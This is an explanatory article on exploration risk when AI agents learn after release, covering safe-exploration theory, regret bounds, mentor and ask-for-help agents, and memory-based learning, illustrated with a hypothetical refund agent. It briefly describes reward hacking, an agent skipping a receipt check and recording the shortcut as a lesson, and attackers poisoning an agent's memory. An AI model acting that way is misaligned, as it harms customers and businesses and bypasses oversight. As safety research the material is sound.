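# Learning after deployment and the return of exploration risk in AI agents

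## Exploration risk and the practice of freezing a model before release

Exploration risk is the chance that an agent causes harm through exploratory actions, which are actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict well and from which it or its trainer learns. Irreversible harm matters most. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting, receiving a score for the result and adjusting its behaviour. The program must try actions before it knows how they will turn out, so some mistakes are inherent in the method and debugging cannot remove them.

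Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, found a practical way around this. They let a model make its mistakes in simulators and sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments with no real customers or bank accounts. They then froze the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers, before releasing it. Several kinds of product now allow some learning after release. Some agents write notes in one session and read them in the next, and a few developers retrain a model on its users' reactions while those users are still working with it.

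### Learning by trial

An AI customer-service agent at an online shop might read a complaint, look up the order, and then refund the money, refuse, ask for a photograph of the damage or pass the case to a person. OpenAI (2026) introduced a similar product, Presence, in July 2026, for agents that resolve issues, use company systems and take approved actions. According to the SiliconANGLE news report *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026), Presence handles about 75% of the support requests OpenAI receives.

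Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses for a set of miniature test worlds from the AI company DeepMind. The process has a set of states (for the refund agent, the complaint and the order history so far), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. The shop might give +1 for a settled complaint and subtract something for money paid out wrongly. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training searches for a policy that maximizes total reward. In a language-model agent, the weights determine most of the policy, and the text in the model's context determines the rest.

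The search involves a trade-off between trying new actions and repeating good ones. Suppose the agent sends every complaint about a damaged item to a human colleague, which satisfies 70% of customers. It has never tried refunding immediately. That might satisfy 80%, or only 50% because most people wanted a replacement, and the agent has no reason to think either is more likely. For a single case, the colleague is the better choice, because a refund has an average success rate of 65%. With a thousand cases ahead, it is better to try refunds first. Fifty trial refunds would satisfy about 2.5 fewer customers on average than the colleague would, and they are nearly always enough to tell 80% from 50%. If the true rate is 80%, switching to refunds satisfies 95 more customers over the remaining 950 cases. There is a one-in-two chance of this, so the expected gain after the trial is 47.5 customers,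 far more than the 2.5 lost on average during it.

This calculation counts a failed trial as one unhappy customer and leaves out the possibility that a fraudster takes the refund and keeps the money.

Learning can also take a great many trials. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps in each of their worlds. With one of them, Rainbow, they began with every move random and lowered the random share steadily to 1% over the first 900,000 steps (one world had its own schedule). That comes to roughly 455,000 random moves per run. A refund agent that learned this way from live customers would pay or withhold money at random several hundred thousand times. Language-model agents start out much better because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about refunds, and they explore by sampling different plausible responses to the same situation. But reinforcement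 learning still works on them by comparing attempts that went well with attempts that went badly, so whoever trains them has to allow some bad attempts.

### The safe exploration problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) presented the problem, under the name safe exploration, in the form that AI safety researchers took up. Reinforcement-learning researchers had already written extensively about it, and Amodei and colleagues thought it was arguably the most studied of the five problems they described. In their example, a fictional office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

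The mop accident has a different cause from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A robot that covers a mess with a sheet to avoid seeing it has the wrong objective, whereas a robot that electrocutes itself may have the right one but know too little about outlets. Leike and colleagues built this difference into their test worlds. In the one for safe exploration, the reward that the agent sees is identical to the score that the designers care about. A better reward for the refund agent would therefore not remove the risk, because the agent would still have to learn the reward for an untried action, either by taking the action or by getting the information some other way.

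Amodei and colleagues pointed out that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. Some pick actions at random, and others treat anything unexplored as promising. Methods that follow a coherent plan over many steps could do even more harm, since a consistently bad plan gets further than random actions. This concern applies well to language-model agents, which are good at coherent plans. Yet a little prior knowledge can often be enough to tell which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

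In practice, engineers often used hand-written rules to prevent danger, such as one that made a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. A shop can similarly cap an agent's refunds at $100, but the cap doesn't stop the agent from closing accounts or making written promises to customers that the shop then has to honour.

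For less predictable settings, Amodei and colleagues set out six lines of research. The first changes the agent's objective so that rare disasters count for more than they would in an average; the refund agent would accept a lower typical score for a smaller chance of a ruinous payment. The second starts from expert demonstrations, so that the agent copies good clerks and deviates only slightly. The third has the agent explore in a simulator. In the fourth, designers let the agent explore freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable. A quadcopter could explore high above the ground, and the shop's agent could experiment with refunds under $20. The fifth requires a trusted policy and a model of the environment, which let designers permit any action from which that policy could still recover. In the sixth, a person approves risky actions beforehand, though the agent may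 act too often or too fast for the person to keep up, and it has to judge correctly which actions to ask about.

Developers of language-model agents came to rely heavily on two of these, simulation and demonstrations in the form of enormous amounts of human writing. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation. They also identified systems with "a continual cycle of learning and deployment" as a separate research problem, since such systems would have to update themselves partly on simulated experience that misrepresents the real consequences.

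### Train, freeze, test, release

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it.

The refund agent might train by talking to simulated customers and moving money in a dummy payment system. In one attempt, it refunds $4,000 for a $40 kettle. A grading program gives the attempt a low score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar payments less likely. The software then resets the environment to its starting state. The changes to the weights remain after the reset, and no one has lost real money. The test worlds of Leike and colleagues work the same way. In one of them, a robot that is not waterproof breaks when it enters the water, the episode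 ends, and the next begins with an intact robot on dry land.

After training, the developer stops changing the weights. Testers probe the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior, and the developer releases the same model they tested. The developer makes later changes in discrete steps, by collecting feedback, training a new version, testing it and swapping it in. Each version therefore finishes learning before people start using it.

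This routine provides several protections, and a product can lose one without losing the others. The reset undoes the consequences of a mistake. The developer chooses the situations the agent learns from and how to score them. Once learning ends, an update must pass a set of tests, called a release gate, before it reaches users. Because every customer gets the same weights, one round of tests covers all the copies.

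A frozen agent does not improve on the job. The Oxford group's imaginary coding assistant, trained in January, has no information about software libraries released in March, and it repeats the same mistake even after its user has corrected it a hundred times. A frozen refund agent would likewise keep mishandling a new kind of kettle fault. Companies therefore have clear commercial reasons to let agents learn after release.

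### Four levels of learning

An agent can store what it learns in several places. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by which part of them adapts. Its four levels are the frozen system, which serves as the baseline, and three levels of learning. The context window, in the second row of the table, is the text a model can take into account when it produces its next answer.

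| Level | What changes through use | How long the change lasts | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | Treats each message as if it were the first |
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | Knows that this customer has already sent a photograph |
| Storage-based | An external store of notes, past chats or files | Across sessions | Reads back last week's note that photographs of broken kettles are usually genuine |
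| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the agent's parts fit together | Across sessions, in every answer that uses them | Has become readier to refund kettles, with no note to explain why |

An agent can learn at more than one level at once, and most agents with a memory also learn in context. Stored memories and weight changes can stay with one user or feed a shared system. For the shop, this determines whether a bad lesson from one customer affects only that customer or can also affect everyone who complains afterwards.

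Pacchiardi and colleagues write z_{s,t} for the system's internal state after turn t of session s, meaning everything inside it that can affect the next answer (earlier messages, stored notes and weights). The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution, p(· | z_{s,t}, x), which depends on both the input and the state. After each turn, an update rule produces a new state from the input, the answer and any feedback from the environment. In a frozen system, z_{s,t} = z_{0,0} for every session and turn, so the same complaint produces the same distribution of answers on the first day and the last. With in-context learning, the state changes during a conversation, but the changes don't carry over to the next one. With storage or weight changes they do, so two initially identical copies of the refund agent become different as they deal with different customers.

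The agent's own behaviour also affects which customers it meets. If it refunds kettles readily, more people with doubtful claims will write in, and the agent will then learn from their cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard this feedback loop as harder to deal with than inputs that don't depend on what the system does.

The system's full state is too large to inspect, so testers work with a summary called the behavioural profile, which covers what the system can do and what it tends to do. Drift is the growing difference between the current profile and the one testers saw, which is why a test result can go out of date even if no one releases a new model.

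Pacchiardi and colleagues count an agent as learning even if it adapts only within a conversation and forgets everything afterwards. For exploration risk, it is more useful to class such an agent as frozen, because use changes neither its weights nor its stored memory, and a mistake with one customer does not affect how it handles the next. Learning after release then means a lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour that its own interactions cause by changing its weights or stored memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases, because these do not adapt continuously and autonomously. That exclusion makes sense for a model released yearly, but it is harder to defend when a company turns its users' reactions into a new version within hours, as Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, has done.

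### Why memory counts

The Oxford post instead reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights. It excludes memory, arguing that a model that recalls a user's name is only looking something up. The distinction matters in practice because someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

An agent with frozen weights can still explore if it keeps notes between tasks. For example, a refund agent might skip the receipt check for an angry customer, see the customer calm down, and write itself a note that skipping the check settles angry complaints quickly. The next week, it skips the check again for someone else. It has tried something on a real customer and changed its behaviour as a result, though its weights have not changed. Deleting the note stops the habit, but the exploration risk arises earlier,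 when the agent first skips the check, and deleting the note does not recover the money.

Stored memories are also harder to delete than this argument implies. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users that to remove something completely, they should delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The list of sources under an answer may not show everything that affected it. Text in a store is still far easier to find and remove than a pattern in the weights, which is a reason to treat the two levels separately, but stored text can also cause harm.

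The Oxford post also says that every interaction with a deployed model "starts fresh". In January 2026, this was true of the weights but no longer true of the products.

### What shipped products do at the end of 2026

Storage-based learning is now an ordinary consumer feature. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of its current memory system, dates the first version to April 2024. That version saved details during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as telling ChatGPT to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes memories without a request from the user. The 2026 system builds on that process and also updates old memories. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. Users can return ChatGPT to the in-context level by turning memory off or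 by opening a temporary chat, which neither uses nor updates memory.

Most of OpenAI's examples are facts and preferences: camera equipment, a vegetarian diet, a dislike of crowded bars. Learning these carries little risk. The risk is greater when the same sort of memory belongs to an agent that acts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record the launch on 29 September of dots, always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. The user connects the apps the agent needs and defines what it may do on its own. By late October some subscribers could text their dot, which used the same memory as it did in the app. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, reported on 2 December that the agents had reached the $20-a-month plan.

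Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can also carry information from one chat to another. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing notes from a file named CLAUDE.md when it starts work on a project.

Learning in the weights is much rarer than memory in shipped products. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as an area of active research, while they treat memory as already in production. Conversations can still affect the weights more slowly, through a separate training run that takes place before any user meets the updated model. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on, but by default it does not train on content from business and enterprise workspaces. Companies using Presence test their agents in simulations before deployment, and OpenAI says the product then uses production conversations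 and quality signals to recommend improvements.

Sandboxed training provides several protections: a reset, chosen situations and scoring, a test before use, and identical copies. Levels of learning after deployment differ in which of these they lose. A refund agent that takes notes on real payments learns without a reset, although its weights are exactly the ones that testers examined. A model that its developer retrains on live users may pass a release gate every time and still learn from situations that no developer chose.

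## Why learning by trial fails when mistakes cannot be undone

Researchers usually measure what an agent loses by learning by trial as regret, which is the reward a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned while learning. The reference is often the best possible policy, but it can be any policy worth matching. In the refund example, the fifty trial refunds had an expected regret of about 2.5 customers relative to the human colleague.

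An agent that keeps testing new actions keeps adding to its regret, so theorists ask how fast regret grows with the number of steps, T. If regret grows more slowly than T, it is sublinear, and the average regret per step approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives roughly √T as the typical growth rate in standard problems. Sublinear regret permits an unlimited number of mistakes as long as they make up a shrinking share of all steps, so the guarantee is useful only if no single mistake does too much harm.

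### Guarantees that assume recovery

Researchers usually rule out severe mistakes by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wrote informally in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complained that researchers presented this as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot fly itself back to the launch pad, and a refund agent that has paid a fraudster has no reliable way to get the money back.

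Resetting the environment after a crash serves the same purpose as assuming ergodicity, because the crash then ruins only one attempt. In simpler problems, where an action affects only the current reward, theorists can instead assume that rewards are bounded. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) explains that an agent can then ignore risk and try everything, since later gains can always make up for an early loss. Theorists can also compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent that has bankrupted a shop then incurs no further regret, because no policy could do better from there.

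Averages can also hide the problem. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, so a company that tested each route with 1,000 new robots making one trip each would prefer the direct one. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it, for a lifetime total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points. Baumann and colleagues call such rewards non-ergodic, in a related sense of the word, because the average over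 many robots differs from the average over one robot's life.

### Low regret without survival

Suppose a learning agent explores on about √T of its first T steps, and each exploratory step carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can undo. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over N exploratory steps is 0.999^N.

| Steps (T) | Exploratory steps | Share of all steps | Chance of no catastrophe |
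|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | about 0.00005 |

This agent does very well by the standard measure, average regret. If an exploratory step loses at most one unit of reward and has no effect on later steps, average regret is at most 0.001 after a million steps and 0.0001 after 100 million, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the chance of survival also falls towards zero, because it depends on the number of exploratory steps, not their share of the total. To have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 exploratory steps, the agent would need a risk of about one in a million per step. If exploration never ends, the agent has a chance of surviving only if the risk per step shrinks fast enough for the sum of the risks to stay finite.

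The calculation assumes that the danger does not fall with experience. An agent that learned from near misses could do better, just as someone who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Plaut and colleagues use this example to illustrate a kind of learning that their model leaves out.

To avoid mistakes that can't be undone, Moldovan and Abbeel allowed only policies from which the agent could return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. The agent must know how to return, not just that a way back exists. If the way back is through one of two doors and the agent can't tell which, it shouldn't go in. Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and they used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The method also requires the agent to start with reasonable beliefs about the environment.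 Even with a 99% chance of returning from each outing, the agent has only a 37% chance of returning from all of 100 outings.

### An agent that has to try everything

An agent that knows nothing about the actions it hasn't tried can't choose wisely which to try. Plaut and colleagues call the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which before it acts.

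Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general result. At every step, their agent acts, observes something and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never resets, and it can be any computable environment, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. V^π_ν(h_t) is the value of policy π in environment ν after the history h_t. This value is the expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less, scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever has a value of 1. V^max_ν(h_t) is the highest value any policy could reach from the same point.

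A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every computable environment ν,

V^max_ν(h_t) − V^π_ν(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

This requirement is weaker than sublinear regret measured from the start. It compares the agent only with what the agent can still achieve, so an agent stuck in a trap easily meets it.

The theorem also needs an assumption about μ, the environment that the agent is really in. Under the No Heaven assumption, no sequence of actions in μ has a value that approaches 1; formally, the limit superior of V^π_μ(h_t) is not 1, with probability 1. The theorem is then:

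*If μ satisfies the No Heaven assumption and π is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1, E happens or becomes inaccessible.*

An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation recurs forever in which following a fixed, computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses every real opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself, so an agent that no longer can has lost much of its ability to act.

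The main step in the proof shows that the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that it carries out some plan only five times in such a situation. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth attempt, and after that pays the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes the sixth attempt in either. In the second environment it therefore keeps passing up a value of 1. Since the real environment has no heaven, the value the agent gets stays below 1 by some margin. This gap never closes, but strong asymptotic optimality requires it to close in every computable environment. The same argument rules out any other finite number of attempts.

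The rest of the argument resembles the survival calculation. If E stays accessible, some plan causes it with probability at least ε on each attempt. After n separate attempts, the chance that E still hasn't happened is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents whose gap vanishes only on average over time. For these agents, either E happens or the share of steps that offer an opportunity for it goes to zero.

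As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues responded by giving their agent, Mentee, the more modest goal of doing as well as a mentor, who could be a person or a trusted program. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. To explore, it hands control to the mentor, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more by watching. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In the long run, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, provided that its planning horizon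 doesn't keep growing.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

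Mentee explores safely, but it can still walk into a trap because it wrongly expects a reward there. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this by making the agent pessimistic. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. When the value it expects drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If L is large enough for a given type of event, the agent's own policy never causes that event before a mentor has done so. More complex events require a larger L. The agent still achieves sublinear regret against its best mentor.

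This safety has drawbacks. No computer can run the agent exactly, the agent avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, and it is only as safe as its mentors. It also needs them for a long time. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen use for their proof, a mentor begins an exploratory turn at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and keeps control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a turn at the millionth step lasts about 230 steps, and the agent then acts for only about 100 steps on average before the next one. A mentor is therefore still in control about 70% of the time at that stage, though this share approaches zero as t grows.

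### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival itself the objective. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either takes an action y_t or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. With π^m for the mentor's policy, regret is the difference between two such products:

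R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t).

If the mentor is perfectly safe, R_T is the agent's probability of causing a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues want its expected value to go to zero as the planned number of steps grows, a far stricter goal than having the average per step go to zero. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the agent gradually learns to manage alone. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

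The model also assumes that advice carries over between similar cases, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For some constant c and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ c‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference in safety, in case x, between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′. If the mentor would refund a kettle with a cracked lid, then refunding one with a cracked handle should be nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do about the cracked handle.

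Even so, in general, any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions has a worst-case expected regret that goes to 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof draws random inputs between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a small one, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and c is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and gets about half of them wrong. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after roughly 450,000 wrong actions the agent's chance of survival is about 0.00001.

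The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove this, still with local generalization, under either of two conditions:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension. For a choice between two actions, this is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs one at a time can force on the best learner.
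- The class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Inputs are σ-smooth if the opponent only picks a probability distribution for each one, and no region gets more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution.

Expected regret then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions of the input, and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) if the inputs stay within a fixed range. The algorithm gives more weight to policies that have predicted the mentor's answers well and usually follows one of those, which keeps wrong actions rare. It asks some questions at random to keep the weights accurate. To limit the harm from each wrong action, it also asks whenever the current input is too far from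 every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

This model covers only safety, but the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards, in an environment with infinitely many states where actions can have permanent effects and nothing resets. It defines regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned by acting from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has nearly the maximum regret. The learnability conditions are the same, except that local generalization now applies to how actions change the state. Both regret and the number of questions are again sublinear. Roughly, an agent that avoids catastrophe as reliably as its mentor also visits similar states, so it has similar chances to earn rewards.

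The guarantee is far from practical. Both quantities grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions (n) and a million steps (T), that is about 534,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. Plaut and colleagues think that data recorded in advance could reduce this significantly, since their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment. Their algorithm must also measure exactly how similar two situations are, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases.

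### What carries over to language-model agents

A refund agent built on a language model is in less danger of destroying itself, because the company can restore it from a backup. But the event E in the theorem can be anything, including paying a fraudster or deleting a customer's only records, and restoring the agent would not reverse either mistake.

The try-everything argument fails here because it assumes that the agent must become optimal in every computable environment, and no developer requires that. The agent therefore never has to find out whether one more $4,000 refund for a kettle would bring maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that sensibly stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never gives a reward. Trying the second action at the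 start is worthwhile, because it has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, and another try has a value of at most about 0.46.

An agent like this isn't necessarily safe, though. Ebtekar and Cohen note that it may avoid traps or head straight for them, depending on its initial beliefs. The survival calculation also applies whether or not the agent is optimal, as long as it keeps exploring and each exploratory step carries some risk. How much language models explore is an empirical question.

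Prior knowledge weakens a different premise, that the agent has no way to tell Heaven from Hell in advance. A language model's training data could make each exploratory step much less risky, but a popular product can also take an enormous number of steps. If each step carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, a million exploratory steps across all copies of the agent leave a 37% chance of no catastrophe, about the same as 1,000 steps at a risk of 0.1% each.

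Knowledge is also least reliable in unfamiliar cases. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. It can't ask for help, but it can do nothing and receive a reward of zero. Acting can bring only limited gains but unlimited losses. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an algorithm that always acts on the first input can have infinite expected regret from that one step. An algorithm that acts only when the input is familiar enough achieves sublinear regret if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when every input is very unfamiliar, because an agent that does nothing doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. A shop's losses are finite, but a few strange cases could still account for most of them.

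Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to keep children in places where they might break an arm but not their neck, until they can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to explore. Training in a sandbox works in much the same way, but it is enough by itself only if the model leaves the sandbox with no mistaken belief that a ruinous action is safe.

An agent that can ask a person for help doesn't always have to take an action to learn about it. Some products already let an agent stop and request approval. But the agent has to notice that it needs help, and Plaut and colleagues assume in their proofs that it can. A refund agent that mistakes a new kind of fraud for an ordinary complaint won't ask for help.

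Approving an action is also different from choosing one. In the models of Mentee and of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never take some very dangerous series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but may still be unable to recognize that it is dangerous. A clerk at the shop would probably never think of sending a refund through a third party's account, but might well approve it if the agent suggested it and gave a plausible reason.

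## When an agent that learns on the job is exploring

Nobody tells an ordinary refund agent to explore. It has a rulebook, some tools and a waiting customer, and it tries to settle the complaint. It may be exploring all the same, because an action can be exploratory even if nobody meant to learn from it. The argument that exploration risk returns after release has five premises:

1. The agent meets situations in which it cannot predict well what its actions will do.
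2. It learns only from the actions it takes, and finds out nothing about the ones it passed over.
3. Its actions affect real people and real systems.
4. Nothing resets the world after a mistake.
5. The lesson lasts, so it changes what the agent does later.

If all five hold, learning on the job brings back the danger that sandboxes and freezing were meant to prevent.

### What each premise needs

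The premise about prediction requires the agent to be ignorant, but an ignorant agent can still be confident. For example, it predicts badly if it gives a new kind of claim a 95% chance of being honest when half of such claims are fraudulent. The premise fails for routine work, such as the ten-thousandth claim for a kettle with a cracked lid.

*OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a learning method around the second premise, with an agent that sees feedback only for the tool it chose. The premise weakens when someone supplies the missing information, such as a supervisor who reviews each case and writes down the right action. The agent can then learn about actions it never tried.

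*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that any harm from a chat has to pass through the user, while an agent can do harm directly. Refusing to act doesn't always avoid harm, since refusing a request to dispatch firefighters could be one of the least safe responses. In the paper's own experiments, however, the agents couldn't do direct harm, because a second language model simulated the result of every action.

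The ability to reset is a matter of degree. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, trained their agents to return to an earlier state before training them to explore. They showed a teacher model two successive states, asked it for an action leading from the later one to the earlier, and trained the agents on the answers that worked. On a phone or a website, a back button is often enough. A shop can cancel store credit, but it can seldom recall a bank transfer, and it can't take back a rude message that a customer has read.

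The last premise fails for an agent that adapts only within one conversation.

A frozen agent can satisfy three of the five premises, since it can meet unfamiliar cases, act on real accounts and have no reset. It can therefore make harmful errors in unfamiliar situations, as a learning agent can. Learning makes the agent's next choice depend on how the last one turned out, and its behaviour can move away from what testers examined. The argument shows only that some risk exists. The size of that risk depends on how dangerous each exploratory action is and how many the agent takes, as in the survival calculation.

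### Three separate harms

Suppose the agent sends $300 to an unfamiliar bank account without the usual check. If a fraudster owns the account, the payment itself has done harm, even if the agent learns the right lesson from it.

Now suppose the customer is honest and leaves a five-star rating. Nobody has lost anything, but the agent draws the wrong lesson from a lucky result and notes that unfamiliar accounts are safe.

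The note affects one person if it is kept in that customer's file, but everyone who complains if it is kept in a memory store that every copy of the agent reads. Approval before payment guards against the bad action, a review of new notes guards against the wrong lesson, and separate memory stores limit how many people a wrong lesson affects, so none of these can replace the others.

Too little exploration can also produce bad lessons. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let models explore three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task. They then gave a summary of each model's findings to a small model, Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks in the same worlds. Compared with having no summary, summaries from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its average success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while summaries from Qwen3-4B itself lowered it by 2.2 points.

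Other failures of deployed agents look similar but have different causes:

| Failure | Cause | Needs learning after release? | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | The agent or its trainer learns from an action with an uncertain outcome | Yes | The agent skips a check and remembers that it went well |
| Distribution shift | The world stops resembling the training data | No | A new fraud fools an agent that never changes |
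| Forgetting | New learning damages an old ability | Yes | The agent improves on kettles and gets worse on toasters |
| Deliberate poisoning | An attacker plants a false lesson | Yes, if the attack comes after release | A fraudster makes small honest claims until the agent notes that the account is trustworthy |

They can occur together. Distribution shift, for instance, makes outcomes harder to predict, and so turns routine actions into exploratory ones.

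A note that an agent stores after an honest mistake can look very similar to one planted by an attacker. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a filter that runs when the agent retrieves a stored experience. It estimates the probability that the experience is part of an attack and the probability that it will make the current task fail. If the risk reaches a set threshold, a language model rewrites the experience and the filter scores it again. This can stop a wrong lesson from guiding a later action, but it can't prevent the action that produced the lesson.

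### Deliberate exploration, accidents and company trials

*OLIVIA* is a clear example of deliberate exploration. It works on agents that alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. The language model stays frozen, but the agent keeps learning from one task to the next through a small added layer that makes the final choice of tool.

Just before each choice, the layer reads the model's hidden state, u, a list of numbers that represents the task and everything done so far. For each action a, it keeps a matrix A_a, which records the situations in which the agent has used that action, and a vector b_a, which records how well it went. From these it calculates θ_a = A_a⁻¹b_a, its current estimate of how reward depends on the situation. It then picks the action with the highest score:

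score(a) = θ_aᵀu + α√(uᵀA_a⁻¹u)

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is an uncertainty bonus, which is large when the agent has rarely used the action in similar situations. The constant α sets its weight. After the action earns a reward r, the layer adds uuᵀ to A_a and ru to b_a, so the bonus shrinks with use.

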